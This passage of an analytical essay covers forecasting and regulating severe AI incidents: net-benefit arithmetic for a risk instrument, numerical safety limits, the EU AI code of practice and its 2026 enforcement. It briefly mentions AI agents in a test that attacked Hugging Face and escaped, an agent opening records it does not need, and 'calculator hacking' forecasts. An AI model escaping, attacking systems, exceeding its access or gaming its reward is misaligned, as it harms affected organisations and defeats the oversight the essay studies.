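When t is 2%, 49 false alarms cancel out the benefit of one correct flag. The instrument made 15 correct flags and 245 false alarms, so its net benefit is 15 − 245/49 = 10 events. The hospitals' judgement made 14 correct flags and 294 false alarms, so its net benefit is 14 − 294/49 = 8 events. Net benefit is usually divided by the number of cases, but these figures are totals.

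The instrument catches one more event, which saves L, and reduces purchases of monitoring from 308 to 260, which saves 48C. It is therefore worth buying if it costs less than L + 48C more than asking the hospitals, which here is $1.96 million, or $1,960 per hospital. A $500 questionnaire for each hospital would be worth buying, but a $5,000 week-long visit by an evaluator would not.

The instrument is useful only if t is between about 0.7% and 5.8%. It is better to monitor every hospital if t is below that range, and none if t is above it. The upper limit for the hospitals' own judgement is about 4.5%. If t is 5%, only the instrument's flags are worth acting on, so a gain of five percentage points can determine whether to act at all.

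One extra event out of 20 could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between sensitivities of 75% and 70% at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,250 intrusions, and therefore more than 60,000 hospitals. They could detect the same difference in specificity with about 1,250 hospitals that had no intrusion, so the reduction in false alarms is much easier to confirm. Even if both methods really catch 14 events, 49 fewer false alarms save $980,000.

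### Combining the two sources

The hospitals could also buy monitoring if either source raises a flag. If the errors are independent, both sources miss 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the events, so they catch 18.5 of the 20 on average. Both sources clear 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of the hospitals without an intrusion, which leaves about 466 false alarms. A stricter rule would require both sources to raise a flag.

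The table shows the net saving in millions of dollars at three prices for the monitoring, if an intrusion costs $1 million.

| Who buys monitoring | Events caught | False alarms | At $5,000 | At $20,000 | At $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hospital | 20 | 980 | 15.0 | 0.0 | −30.0 |
| Those that either source flags | 18.5 | 466 | 16.1 | 8.8 | −5.7 |
| Those that the instrument flags | 15 | 245 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
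| Those that judge themselves at risk | 14 | 294 | 12.5 | 7.8 | −1.4 |
| Those that both sources flag | 10.5 | 74 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 6.3 |

It is best to act on either flag if monitoring is cheap, and to wait for both if it is expensive. In both cases, adding the hospitals' judgement to the instrument saves more than replacing the judgement with the instrument did.

But the errors are probably not independent. Most instruments for partner violence rely on the woman's own answers. A hospital and an AI checklist may likewise both rely on the developer's safety report, and if the developer overlooked a kind of attack, both will miss it. If the hospitals' judgement catches only one of the five events that the instrument misses, instead of 3.5, and the false alarms stay independent, acting on either flag catches 16 events. Even at $5,000, the saving then falls to $13.6 million, slightly less than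 with the instrument alone. An evaluator can measure this overlap by recording each source's answer before sharing it with the other.

### For and against using a slightly better forecast

A slightly better forecast is most worth using when the losses are large and the precautions cost little. If 100,000 organisations used such agents, the same five-point gain would mean catching 100 more intrusions a year. For an event that costs $100 billion, cutting the probability by a tenth of a percentage point reduces the expected loss by $100 million. An instrument also leaves a record of the answers, the score and the cut-off, which an auditor can later compare with what happened.

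One danger is that the hospitals the instrument clears will become careless. Those 740 hospitals still have five intrusions among them, and one more would erase the instrument's advantage in events caught. Ziosi and colleagues have a similar concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A safety case can't rule out risks that nobody has identified, so it may create a false sense of safety.

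Relying on a risk score can also discourage staff from reporting what they notice. If a hospital's managers have said that they will base decisions on the score alone, a nurse who sees an AI agent opening records it doesn't need may not speak up. The hospital then loses warnings from staff, and the score may lose some of the data it is based on.

Developers can also game a threshold. Suppose the limit is 1%, the true risk is 2%, and a risk model built in good faith has a 25% chance of producing an estimate below the limit. A developer that commissions five independent models and submits the lowest estimate has a 76% chance of passing.

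The most serious objection is that the numbers behind a threshold may be wrong. The hospital example assumes a base rate of 2%. If it were really 0.2%, the instrument would detect 1.5 intrusions with about 250 false alarms, and acting on its flags at $20,000 each would lose $3.5 million. Nobody has measured the base rate, the sensitivity or the specificity for severe AI incidents.

### Ranking, choosing safeguards and stopping a release

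A forecast needs the least accuracy when it is used only to rank cases for closer review. Only the order matters, so the probabilities can be wrong. If inspectors can visit 100 of the 1,000 hospitals, choosing at random would include about two of the 20 that face an intrusion. Choosing at random from the hospitals that the instrument flags would include about six, and relying on the hospitals' own judgement would include four or five. A hospital that the inspectors skip is no worse off, as long as it keeps its usual protection.

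Choosing between safeguards requires knowing how much each one reduces the risk. If one safeguard cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss by 40% and another at the same price cuts it by 10%, the first is better whatever the original chance was. But whether either is worth buying depends on that chance. The better safeguard is worth $400,000 if the chance is 0.1% and $40 million if it is 10%. The proposal for automated insider forecasts is based on forecasts of disaster under current plans. Abaluck concedes that these can show that some action is needed but not which one. Forecasts of each remedy's effects would be more relevant to the decision, but they depend heavily on the remedy's details.

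A regulator deciding whether to permit a release needs to know whether the total risk is above a limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the central estimate is 0.5%, with a 90% range from 0.05% to 5%. The cost-loss rule uses the average probability, which is about 1.3% if the errors are symmetrical in relative terms. That is above the limit, even though the central estimate is below it. For 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, the central estimate would have to be 0.1% or less. The estimate also has to include every important way harm could happen. An instrument that ranks AI models slightly better than its predecessor doesn't help with this decision unless its probabilities are also well calibrated.

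### Limits stated as probabilities

Other industries do use numerical limits. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. In the British nuclear industry, according to Ziosi and colleagues, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks in between are usually tolerable only if the operator has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable.

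Accident records are too sparse to confirm that an airline meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would average one such failure about every 330 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from parts whose failure rates they can test, as they did for reactors. The causes of an AI model's behaviour are much harder to separate and test.

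Opinions on AI also vary too widely for such limits to work. The two British limits differ by a factor of 100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics'. If estimates of a nuclear risk differed that much, one could be unacceptable and the other broadly acceptable, and the regulator's choice of experts would determine how the risk was classified.

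Touzet and colleagues looked at five sectors (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimate. They want the same for AI, but think current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees.

Many AI developers avoid absolute limits on risk and instead ask how much risk a new model adds over a baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. For example, if each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth new model could be 2.6 times as risky as the original.

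The cost-loss rule can suggest a limit, which may be far below Abaluck's example of a 10% chance of human extinction within a year. Abaluck accepts that even a modest risk could justify a shutdown. Suppose a pause costs $1 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk, and we value each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. The pause is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.125%. A limit that low would be hard to apply because no forecaster has shown they can tell 0.1% from 0.2% for an event of this kind.

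### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets no numerical limit. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Signatories have to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm for each systemic risk, using at least state-of-the-art methods. They may give ranges for the percentage probability and the damage in euros, or just write "unlikely" and "high", so they can comply without stating a probability that anyone could later score. They must normally sort models into risk tiers based on capabilities, and can add risk estimates. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. If a model fails them, the signatory has to restrict or withhold it, add safeguards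 and assess it again before going ahead.

A safety margin is one of two provisions that could make accuracy matter more. It has to allow for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", but there is no formula for doing so. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of about 21, so one strict option for a developer with such a record would be to require forecasts no higher than 1/21 of its limit. Ziosi and colleagues found in February 2026 that developers often left out safety margins.

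The other provision requires signatories to forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The forecast can be a probability distribution. If five developers each made forecasts for the four risks that the code specifies (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), they would produce 20, and many might have outcomes within a few years. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for these rules, could score them to test how well developers predict capabilities, though not how well they predict harm.

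It is less clear whether the AI Office has the staff to do this. When the Commission published the final code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wrote that nobody at the office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments. They called for a foresight unit and 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

### Enforcement in 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports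 that in July the AI Office had discussed with signatories how data on real use could complement pre-release tests.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents in a test, and some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the lawyers are right, the risk estimates required by the law could leave out incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

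In early November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Virkkunen called such requests a first step and said investigations were possible, although Punto Informatico had described the earlier requests as an investigation. No fine appears to have followed.

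The questions made public so far cover outside testing, monitoring and the number of incidents, but not the accuracy of the developers' risk estimates. A full count of incidents would still help forecasters, especially if the Commission also found out how many agents the developers ran and for how long.

### Precaution without probabilities

If nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a severe incident, a government might do better to take precautions without an estimate. The European code is partly consistent with this view, since its preamble gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Ziosi and colleagues also consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, because it is difficult to apply to harms that are hard to quantify.

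One alternative is robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that does acceptably well across them. Suppose an AI system could cause a $10 billion loss. Monitoring costs $5 million and halves the risk, while a pause costs $300 million and cuts it by 90%. The table shows the cost of each option plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars.

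| Chance of the loss | Do nothing | Monitoring | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 5.5 | 300.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 55 | 310 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 505 | 400 |

Monitoring is at most $105 million worse than the best option, while a pause can be up to $299 million worse and doing nothing up to $600 million worse. A government could therefore choose monitoring without deciding which of the three probabilities is right.

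Probabilities still affect which futures the government considers. If it adds a future in which the chance of the loss is 50%, monitoring costs $2,505 million and a pause only $800 million. Monitoring can then be $1,705 million worse than the best option, so the pause becomes the safest choice. Leaving out that future requires arguing that a 50% chance is implausible, which is a judgement about probability. Precautions can also cause harm. A pause might delay a medicine or a tool for repairing software flaws, and a rule that only requires avoiding severe harm doesn't determine which harm to risk.

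A government often needs to know only whether the probability of a loss is above the cost of preventing it divided by the size of the loss. If a second barrier around a test environment costs $1 million and would prevent a $1 billion loss, it is worth building if the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 20% can all support building it.
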